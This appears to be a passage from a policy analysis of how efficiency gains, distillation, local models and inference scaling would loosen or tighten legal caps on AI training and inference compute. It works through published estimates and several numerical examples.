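A reduction in training compute loosens a cap on inference only if the finished model is smaller or finishes a task in fewer tokens. Researchers often assume, as Gundlach and colleagues do, that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. This follows from the common practice of training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so setting D to 20N gives 120 × N². If the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold, N falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and so do the operations per token.

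| Estimate | Annual fall in training compute | Implied annual fall in FLOP per token | Work under a fixed cap after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 9 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.4-fold | 36 times |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 100 times |
| Scher's own estimate, 2025 | 20-fold | 4.5-fold | 400 times |
| Scher's weighted average, 2025 | 60-fold | 7.7-fold | 3,600 times |

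A cap on training compute would weaken at the rates in the second column, so it needs much steeper cuts than a cap on inference. The tenfold row happens to match the 3.2-fold annual fall inferred from the prices of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond. But the price-based figure includes gains from better use of chips, and the square-root rule is only approximate.

The rule is least reliable when a saving applies only to data or only to parameters. If a developer finds data that is twice as useful per token, it can halve D and keep N the same. Training then takes half the compute, but the finished model is the same size and costs as much to run. If instead a new design makes each parameter twice as effective, the model can be half the size and use half the operations per token. The square root applies when the saving is split equally between data and parameters. Ho writes that the 2024 evidence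 pointed to data as the larger source, but the uncertainty was so large that small changes to the analysis could reverse the result. The saving in inference could therefore be well below the square root of the saving in training.

Developers can also train a smaller model on more text. Suppose α and β in the loss formula are both one-third, and a developer starts from the combination of N and D that needs the least training compute for a given loss. Halving the model's size without increasing the loss then takes about 2.5 times as much text and 23% more training compute. A model a quarter of the size needs about 14 times as much text and 3.6 times the training compute, and no amount of text is enough for a model an eighth of the size. A company under a tight inference cap and a loose training cap would probably accept the extra training.

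Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models gives enough data to estimate the savings in both training and inference. Qwen2.5-72B uses 72 billion parameters per token and took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, uses about 3.3 billion parameters per token and took 7.8×10^23 FLOP to train. The newer model scores higher than the older one if it reasons before answering.

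Training compute fell 11-fold and operations per token fell 22-fold. But the newer model used 60 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. The total operations needed to generate the answers therefore fell about threefold, from 1.2×10^18 to 4×10^17, a rate of about sixfold per year.

Scher estimates that the cost of running the tests rose from about $3.40 to $38, because hosting companies also charged more per token for the newer model. A regulator tracking the price of these two models would conclude that the work now cost 11 times as much, even though a fixed cap on operations would allow three times as much work.

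### Limits to further gains

Some savings can happen only once. A provider can't avoid the same recalculation twice, and a better balance between model size and data was also a one-time gain. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that this rebalancing cut training compute by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

The minimum size of a model that can do a given job is harder to estimate. A model needs enough parameters to store the facts a task requires, although it needs fewer if it can search documents. Progress could also slow if training runs stopped growing, to the extent that past gains depended on scale.

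Recent data from OpenAI shows no slowdown. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released the company's internal measurements of perplexity, a way of expressing the loss, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the logarithm of perplexity fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

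Larger training runs also lower perplexity, so converting the acceleration into an efficiency gain requires knowing how much compute each model used. If most of the acceleration came from better methods, estimates based on data up to 2025 would be too low for the models companies now use.

Progress also continues after pre-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Better fine-tuning and reasoning could therefore keep making models of a given size more capable even if pre-training stopped improving. Some of those gains come from longer reasoning, which uses more tokens, so the gains would weaken a cap on operations by less than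 the scores suggest.

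## Distillation and small models that run on local machines

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model needs fewer operations per token, so it can do more work under the same compute cap. It may also fit on a laptop or an office server, which lets people move work out of data centres to machines where nobody counts the operations.

### How a small model learns from a large one

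Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary training, the target is the one token that actually comes next in a text. In distillation, a large model called the teacher reads the same text, and its whole set of probabilities becomes the target for a small model called the student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the standard loss. In its simplest form it is:

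loss = −Σ p_teacher(a) × ln p_student(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. The loss is large when the student gives a low probability to tokens that have a high probability under the teacher, and smallest when their probabilities match.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. A student that gives them 50%, 40% and 10% has a loss of 0.74. If it matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be 0.38. A web page would supply only the word "Canberra", while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. The training program adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this over billions of tokens.

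Another version uses only the teacher's finished text. The teacher answers a large set of questions, and the student trains on the answers as if people had written them. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls this sequence-level distillation. Because it doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, a developer can do it with a closed model available only through an API. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way.

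If a student trained on a teacher's text makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation that its training never covered, and its errors grow over a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a remedy in which the student writes the answer itself, the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token, and training pushes the student away from tokens that the teacher would have been unlikely to write.

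Many developers now use distillation to combine the skills of several models rather than to make a smaller one. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the makers of DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model, usually of the same size as the specialists. This can improve the model's performance, but distillation reduces the operations per token only when the student is smaller than its teachers.

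### Why copying takes less compute than the original training

DeepSeek used about 4×10^24 FLOP to train its reasoning model R1, and Epoch AI estimates that distilling it takes around 4 billion tokens of text. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating that text takes about 3×10^20 FLOP. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on the text for a single pass takes another 8×10^20. The total is about 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the compute used to train R1.

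Distillation takes little compute partly because the teacher gives feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, a model gets one score for a whole attempt at a problem, and that score doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3 team compared the two methods on a small model, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces their results. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and brought the model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME, while distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

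Thinking Machines Lab then did something similar with an 8-billion-parameter model. Raising its AIME score to 70% took about 1.4×10^21 FLOP, counting the operations of both teacher and student. A server with eight H100s running at 30% of its rated speed could do that in a week.

These figures exclude the pre-training of the student models, which for R1 were existing Qwen2.5 models. If the 32-billion-parameter version was pre-trained on about 18 trillion tokens, like the 72-billion-parameter version, its pre-training took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as all of R1's training. The 7-billion-parameter version would have taken about 8×10^23 FLOP under the same assumption. Distillation therefore saves the most compute when a suitable small model already exists, and such models can now be downloaded.

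A developer can also use distillation for pre-training. Busbridge and colleagues tested this with teachers and students of up to 12.6 billion parameters. When a teacher already existed, distillation gave a better student than ordinary training on the same budget, up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size. If the developer also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student, ordinary training was better. With enough data and compute, ordinary training did at least as well in every case. A stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because its probabilities were too hard for the small model to imitate.

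### What survives in a small model

Epoch AI compares R1 with four students of different sizes. The last column below uses the rule of two FLOP per active parameter:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond | FLOP per token, compared with R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | Same |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 1.2 times fewer |
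| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 2.6 times fewer |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 5 times fewer |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 25 times fewer |

The students loosen a cap on operations more for some tasks than for others. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the smallest student answers 84% correctly with a twenty-fifth of the operations per token. On GPQA Diamond, it does only a little better than guessing, which would score 25%. Anson Ho, who wrote the comparison, thinks distillation can preserve a broad set of abilities with several times less compute, but he would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could do so.

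The 32B student needs almost as many operations per token as R1, because R1 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. But the student needs far less memory. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 336 GB in 4-bit format, while the student takes up 16 GB and fits on one gaming graphics card. A cap on operations would restrict the two models almost equally, although only the student can run on an ordinary desktop computer.

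Developers have also been improving small models without a teacher. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University, tracks "capability density", which is the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, divided by the number that model actually has. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the Tsinghua group fitted a trend to 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

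That is about 12-fold a year, which would loosen a cap on inference much faster than the fall of roughly threefold a year that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices. The law probably overstates the real saving. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That tenfold reduction over three years is only about 2.2-fold a year, whereas doubling every 3.5 months, the rate Li uses, would have produced a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

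Developers have also achieved part of the gain through extra training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training text per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models were trained on about 20 times as much as the standard 2022 rule recommends. A cap on training compute would restrict this method.

Li's main finding is that the densing law doesn't hold for factual knowledge. Better training can fit reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but a model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum, so it has to store it. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models' gain in factual knowledge over older ones of the same size was a tenth of what the densing law predicted, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

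A small model's limited knowledge matters less for delegated work when the user can supply the necessary information. A model that handles insurance claims needs the insurer's rules and the customer's file, and the company can provide both as text. The limit matters more for work that draws on broad knowledge nobody has collected in advance, such as spotting that a symptom fits a rare disease. Li found that knowledge in mixture-of-experts models depends more on the total number of parameters than on the number active at one time. A data centre can therefore provide broad knowledge with few operations per token, while a laptop is limited by its memory.

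### How far open and local models trail

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 measurement. Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, counts the months from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did. The lag was almost twice as long on benchmarks with private questions as on those with public ones, probably because some developers train on public questions or tune their models to them.

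The most detailed test on cyber tasks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on short exercises and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes a similar measurement from October for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
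|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

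All these figures are measured back from today's best open model to the closed model it matches, so they don't predict how long today's best closed models will keep their lead. AISI cautions that its result doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The models in the table are too large for a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The original analysis, from August 2025, estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on an Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. According to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the analysis also warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks,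 so the lag in real use may be longer.

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have repeated that analysis, but its index allows a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. It would fit on the same card in 4-bit format. Epoch AI gives it a score of 144.9. On the same index, the best closed model at the end of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 passed 147 in April. That makes the lag 10 or 11 months, though the margin of error on Qwen's score allows anything from a few months to more than a year. The score is for the version that Alibaba hosts, and a compressed copy on a home computer might do slightly worse.

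Expensive laptops can run better models than one graphics card can. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index to track the best open model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the maximum memory stayed the same. The 2026 model is DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to about two bits per parameter. A month later, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded 51 for GLM-5.2 and 60 for Claude Fable 5, then the best closed model. The laptop may be further behind than these scores suggest, because the 47 probably comes from the full version of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

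A company with a server room can avoid that lag. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough for an open-weight model with a trillion parameters in 4-bit format. The company then faces only the delay for open-weight models in general, about four to ten months.

### How much everyday work local models can do

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters on about a million questions, half of them real prompts to ChatGPT. At least one local model gave a satisfactory answer to 88.7% of the questions, a figure that assumes the right model is always chosen for each question. Individual models scored between 49.6% (Qwen3-4B) and 71.4% (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b). On the chat prompts, an answer counted as satisfactory if another AI model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, an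 open model. This was a lower bar than a comparison with the best closed models would have set.

The share of questions that local models could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. The researchers also measured "intelligence per watt", which is accuracy divided by the power the chip draws. It rose 5.3-fold over the two years, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better chips. Hazy Research's *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), a look back by the same Stanford group, explains that earlier benchmarks measured accuracy and energy use separately.

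Accuracy per joule is the more useful figure for a cap in megawatts, because it also reflects how quickly a chip finishes. It rose 18-fold, or about 4.2-fold a year, and better chips contributed more to the gain than better models did. A site with a fixed power supply could therefore have produced about 18 times as many correct answers to these questions in 2025 as in 2023.

Suppose a company receives 10 million such requests a day, and a cap lets it process 3 million in data centres. If it can identify the 71% that a local model handles well, it needs the data centre for only 2.9 million, and the cap no longer restricts it. Sorting the requests isn't trivial, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that software that routes 80% of questions correctly would achieve about 80% of the possible savings. They found that, with ideal sorting, combining local and cloud models cut compute, energy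 and cost by 60% to 80% compared with using the cloud alone, so companies would have a reason to do this even without a cap.

### Long tasks

A single question is the easiest case for a small model, because a long task requires an agent to get many steps right in a row. If a small model gets 98% of steps right and a large one 99.5%, the difference on one step is small. Over 100 steps with no chance to correct an error, the small model would finish about 13% of its tasks and the large one about 61%.

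AISI's longest test showed a gap of this kind between open and closed models. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then. AISI couldn't tell whether the models lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan.

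The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

Newer open models have improved on this. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Open models are also much cheaper where they succeed. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time.

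These models need a server, and there is much less evidence on how models that fit on a laptop handle long tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found the same broad patterns in a small extension with multi-step tasks, but their main results cover only single questions. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* who pays for Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes uses Qwen3.6 27B, a laptop-sized model, and likes that it automates dull coding work while forcing close supervision. If that experience is typical, laptop models in 2026 help people work faster more often than they take over whole jobs.

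Compute thresholds are least able to limit the delegation of short, repetitive decisions. Sorting job applications or answering routine complaints takes few steps, so local models can already do much of this work. Projects that run for days without supervision will probably stay in data centres longer, where a cap would still restrict them. But models on consumer hardware lag the most capable ones by about a year, so the range of work that can be done locally is growing quickly.

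### Work that leaves the count

Inspectors can count chips in data centres, and regulators can ask API providers for billing records, but neither method covers models running on a company's own laptops. When work moves to those laptops, a register of compute use shows a fall in delegation even though the company still delegates the same amount of work to AI.

If each of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States had a laptop that ran a model the size of Qwen 3.5 Flash at 100 tokens a second, the laptops could together write 10 billion tokens a second. (Apple's M4 Max chip reads its memory at 546 GB a second, which would allow up to about 360 tokens a second per laptop.) That is 20 times what a cluster at Aguirre's inference limit could write with a model using 100 billion parameters per token. The laptops would use 6×10^19 FLOP/s in total, less than the cluster. People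 would not run them all day, and the small model would do less with each token, but the laptops would write as many tokens as the cluster if they ran 5% of the time.

A per-machine compute limit can't easily cover this work either. Aguirre's remote-permission system starts at 10^18 FLOP/s, and a server with eight H100s runs at less than a hundredth of that at 16-bit precision. A threshold low enough to include such a server would also cover many ordinary offices.

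Moving work to local machines also wastes energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of local chips running the same model. They tested one question at a time, and data centres do better still when they serve many users together. A tight cap on data centres could therefore raise total electricity use while lowering recorded compute.

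Ansari rates inference controls using evidence from commercial providers and treats local use as a gap in what those controls cover. Ansari cites Gomes, who concludes that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Monitoring individual requests would also raise more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs, and those problems would probably be worse on a personal computer.

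AISI points out that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, because people can copy it and run it on private systems. Tightening a cap on data centres every year would not reduce the range of work that people can do with models they already have.

### Charging a model with its teacher's training

In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes counting a distilled model's training compute as its own plus that of the larger model that supplied its data. For example, the 7B model distilled from R1 took about 8×10^23 FLOP to pre-train, on the earlier assumption, and R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP to train. The rule would count about 4.8×10^24 FLOP for the 7B model, six times its own total.

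This rule closes a gap in limits on training. Without it, a company could train a model with 9×10^26 FLOP, distil it into one that needed only 10^24, and present the distilled model as a minor system. Under the rule, the original model's compute counts toward the distilled model's total, which puts it just below Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. The distilled model would also lose the exemption from strict liability that Aguirre proposes for models whose compute is at least ten times below the caps.

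The rule would be hard to apply to models trained on the open web, where AI models have written some of the text. Read strictly, it could count the training compute of several large models toward the total for almost every new model. A regulator would need to set a minimum share of AI-written text for the rule to apply. Enforcing it would also require evidence of which models were distilled from which. Li reports that models with a shared lineage tend to give the same wrong answers about obscure facts, and that other researchers have developed tests that detect some kinds of distillation with more than 94% accuracy.

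The rule does not affect a limit on inference, because training compute, whether the student's or the teacher's, cancels out of Aguirre's inference rate. At 10^20 FLOP/s, R1 could generate about 1.4 billion tokens a second and its 7B student about 7 billion, and both would comply with the limit.

A regulator could try to divide the teacher's training compute among the tokens the student writes. If people used the 7B student to write 10^15 tokens, R1's training would add 4×10^9 FLOP to each, on top of the 1.4×10^10 it takes to run the student. At 10^16 tokens the addition would shrink to 4×10^8. The addition would be smallest for the most heavily used models, which a limit on delegation should restrict most.

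Counting each of the student's tokens as if the teacher had written it would avoid that problem and cancel the saving from distillation. But a developer could then train a small model on more text without a teacher, and each of its tokens would count only for the operations used to generate it. Busbridge and colleagues' results suggest that, given enough data and compute, such a model would be at least as good as a distilled one.

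## Harder tasks use more compute, which works the other way

Better chips, better software and distillation make it cheaper to do work that AI can already do. But the newest abilities have become more expensive, because record-setting models write long chains of reasoning before they answer and an agent may take hundreds of steps on one job. A fixed cap on compute therefore restricts new and difficult work much more than routine work, at least for a while.

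### The price of the best score

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running each benchmark on the model that held the record at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

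The researchers then estimated how much of the progress came from higher spending. They fitted this equation to the models that offered the best value at each date, first without the cost term and then with it:

logit(score) = α + β_t × time + β_p × ln(cost of running the benchmark)

On GPQA Diamond, β_t is 1.30 a year without the cost term and 0.68 with it, so scores improved about half as fast when spending stayed the same. Starting from 50%, a year of progress would raise the score to 79% at the first rate and 66% at the second.

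Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks. The record advanced only 12% faster than the cost-adjusted trend on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME. On AIME, a run costing $0.10 reached about the same score as a $1.00 run had three months earlier. A cap that cut spending tenfold would therefore have delayed this ability by about three months.

These rates are a weak basis for a forecast. The data include only seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks. Among the seven, adding the cost term doesn't change the time trend. The data also cover a period when developers were making a one-time shift from models that answer immediately to models that reason at length.

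### Why longer reasoning costs more with every use

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that rising inference costs follow from how developers now improve their models. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots o1's score on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. Each covers about a 100-fold range of compute.

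A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In general, the increase in reinforcement learning has to be the square of the increase in inference compute to produce the same gain, so ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model reason three times as long.

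At first, scaling up reinforcement learning still added little to total training compute because developers used so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase takes total training compute from 1.01 times the pre-training compute to 1.1 times. But xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when training Grok 4. From that point, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

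Ord concludes that reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one early case. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a paper version of the essay, Ord expects that most further gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

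### Denain's reply

Replying in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that extra inference is frequently more cost-effective than extra reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve. Denain disagrees about how long the high cost lasts.

Denain's main example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them at a high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 solved as many with about 5 million tokens at a low setting. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each one cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. At that pace, it would fall about fivefold in a year.

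If the price of a token reflects the compute behind it, a fixed cap on operations now allows three times as much of this work, while a fixed cap on output tokens allows almost nine times as much.

Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first becomes able to do it would cost $500 two years later. Denain adds that the fall could slow, since a model probably needs some minimum size to work well as an agent. Distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

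Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and each slope comes from a handful of points. The slope may also depend on the training method. In one published comparison, which used far less compute than OpenAI did, a newer reinforcement learning method gave more than twice the slope of a standard one.

Ord and Denain are both right, because Ord describes what a new ability costs at launch and Denain describes what the same ability costs later. Ord's broader worry that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence now looks weaker, since OpenAI's own measurements show pre-training gains speeding up from February 2026. Epoch AI also notes that models are getting better at solving problems in a single step, without writing out their reasoning, which could reduce the tokens that hard tasks need.

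However, Denain's rate measures falling prices, which partly reflect cheaper chips and thinner margins. This matters for estimating how long a cap would delay a new ability. If a task needs R times more compute than the cap allows, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, it fits under the cap after ln R ÷ ln g years. For a task 100 times too large, that is two to three years if compute falls as fast as Denain's prices, and just over four years if software cuts it threefold a year.

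### Cost per task and cost per hour of work

Longer tasks cost more partly because they involve more work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divided the cost of reaching each horizon by its length to get an hourly rate, which can be compared with about $120 an hour for a human engineer.

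At their most economical, models cost from $0.40 an hour for the cheapest to $40 an hour for o3, the most expensive. Hourly costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much (about $240 rather than $10). At its limit of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate, for a task that it would fail half the time.

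Ord calls this moderate evidence from a small set of models. METR had estimated the OpenAI models' prices from those of the older o1, so the true figures could be several times lower. The method probably also overstates the hourly rates. It divides the cost in METR's chart, which is the budget allowed for each task, by the model's horizon. But that horizon depends partly on the model's successes with longer tasks, which need the largest budgets.

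So the cost per task is clearly rising at the frontier, but the cost per hour of human work replaced may not be. If a task that would take a person ten times as long uses ten times as much compute, a fixed compute cap allows a tenth as many tasks but the same number of hours of delegated work. Harder tasks reduce the hours that can be delegated under a cap only if they need more compute for each hour of work they replace.

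### What inference scaling changes for governance

Growth in inference weakens laws that count only training compute, as Ansari warned, but it strengthens limits on running AI. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, points out that if a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. A new model would then take on 1% as many tasks on its first day as an equally capable model that needed no extra reasoning.

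The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people. Ord thinks this could give policymakers and safety researchers time to study such systems before they change much. Stealing or downloading a model would also be worth less, since whoever ran it would still have to pay for inference. The most demanding work would therefore tend to stay in data centres, where inspectors can count chips.

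However, companies could spread demanding work over many smaller data centres, because running a model, unlike most large training runs, doesn't require one enormous site. This would help them stay under a limit that applies to each cluster separately.

Companies can also adjust how much inference compute they use for each task. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple, intuitive one. A larger pre-trained model, by contrast, uses more compute on every task. A company could therefore save almost all of its compute allowance for a few difficult jobs and do the rest of its work with very little.

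### A routine task and a hard one under the same cap

Suppose a country caps all its AI work at 10^20 FLOP/s, and its chips achieve 30% of their rated speed. That gives it about 2.6×10^24 FLOP a day to share between two kinds of work:

- A routine decision, such as checking a benefit claim, takes a clerk five minutes. An AI model needs 10,000 tokens at 2×10^11 FLOP each, or 2×10^15 FLOP. The country wants 100 million of these a day.
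- A software project takes an engineer 80 hours. A team of agents needs a billion tokens from a model five times the size, or 10^21 FLOP. The country wants 20,000 of these a day.

The project uses as much compute as 500,000 routine decisions but replaces only as much human time as 960 of them, so routine decisions replace about 520 times as many hours per operation. A company short of compute would therefore do the routine work first, unless an hour of engineering were worth several hundred times as much as an hour of clerical work.

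At the start, the routine decisions use 8% of the allowance, and the remaining 92% is enough for about 2,400 projects. The cap blocks nearly nine out of ten projects but none of the routine decisions.

Now suppose software cuts the compute for both tasks threefold a year, while the hardest job that AI can do needs four times as much compute each year as the hardest job of the year before. The fourfold figure is near the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found, after allowing for cheaper chips. Two years later, the country is in this position:

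| Task | Compute at the start | Done per day at the start | Compute after two years | Done per day after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine decision | 2×10^15 FLOP | All 100 million | 2.2×10^14 FLOP | All 100 million |
| 80-hour project | 10^21 FLOP | 2,400 of 20,000 | 1.1×10^20 FLOP | All 20,000 |
| Newest kind of project | Not yet possible | None | 1.6×10^22 FLOP | About 22 |

The cap held back the 80-hour projects for about two years and now restricts only a newer, harder kind of project. The routine decisions never came close to the limit, even though they accounted for 98% of the human hours that AI replaced at the start.

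The cap would have to be about 26 times lower to stop even half of the routine decisions, which would leave no compute for projects. After two years of software progress, it would have to be another nine times lower. A regulator worried mainly about AI decisions on people's benefits, loans and job applications would therefore have to ban nearly all demanding AI work before the cap had much effect on these decisions.

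The split between the two kinds of work is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a whole economy. The same cap would be much more effective in a country that delegated mostly long projects. It would also be much more effective in a country whose clerical decisions needed long chains of reasoning, because each decision would use far more than 10,000 tokens.

### Demand is growing faster than supply

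Demand for AI is growing fast enough that a limit on compute would keep constraining its use. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate between 500 million tokens a second (for long agent sessions) and 20 billion (for shorter requests) if they all ran Kimi K2.6. This capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while two rough measures of demand, the tokens processed by Google and by all providers together, were growing about tenfold a year.

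All providers together processed around 5 billion tokens a second, including the text their models read. A cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s and running at 30% of that speed could process 150 million tokens a second with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. About 33 such clusters could have handled all of this traffic.

Epoch AI warns that these comparisons are rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the traffic goes to small models. If demand outruns supply, Epoch expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, while the largest models go to work that justifies the price, such as coding. Anthropic has already reduced its quotas at peak hours. A legal cap on compute would create the same kind of shortage, and would probably also reserve the largest models for demanding work and move routine work to smaller ones.

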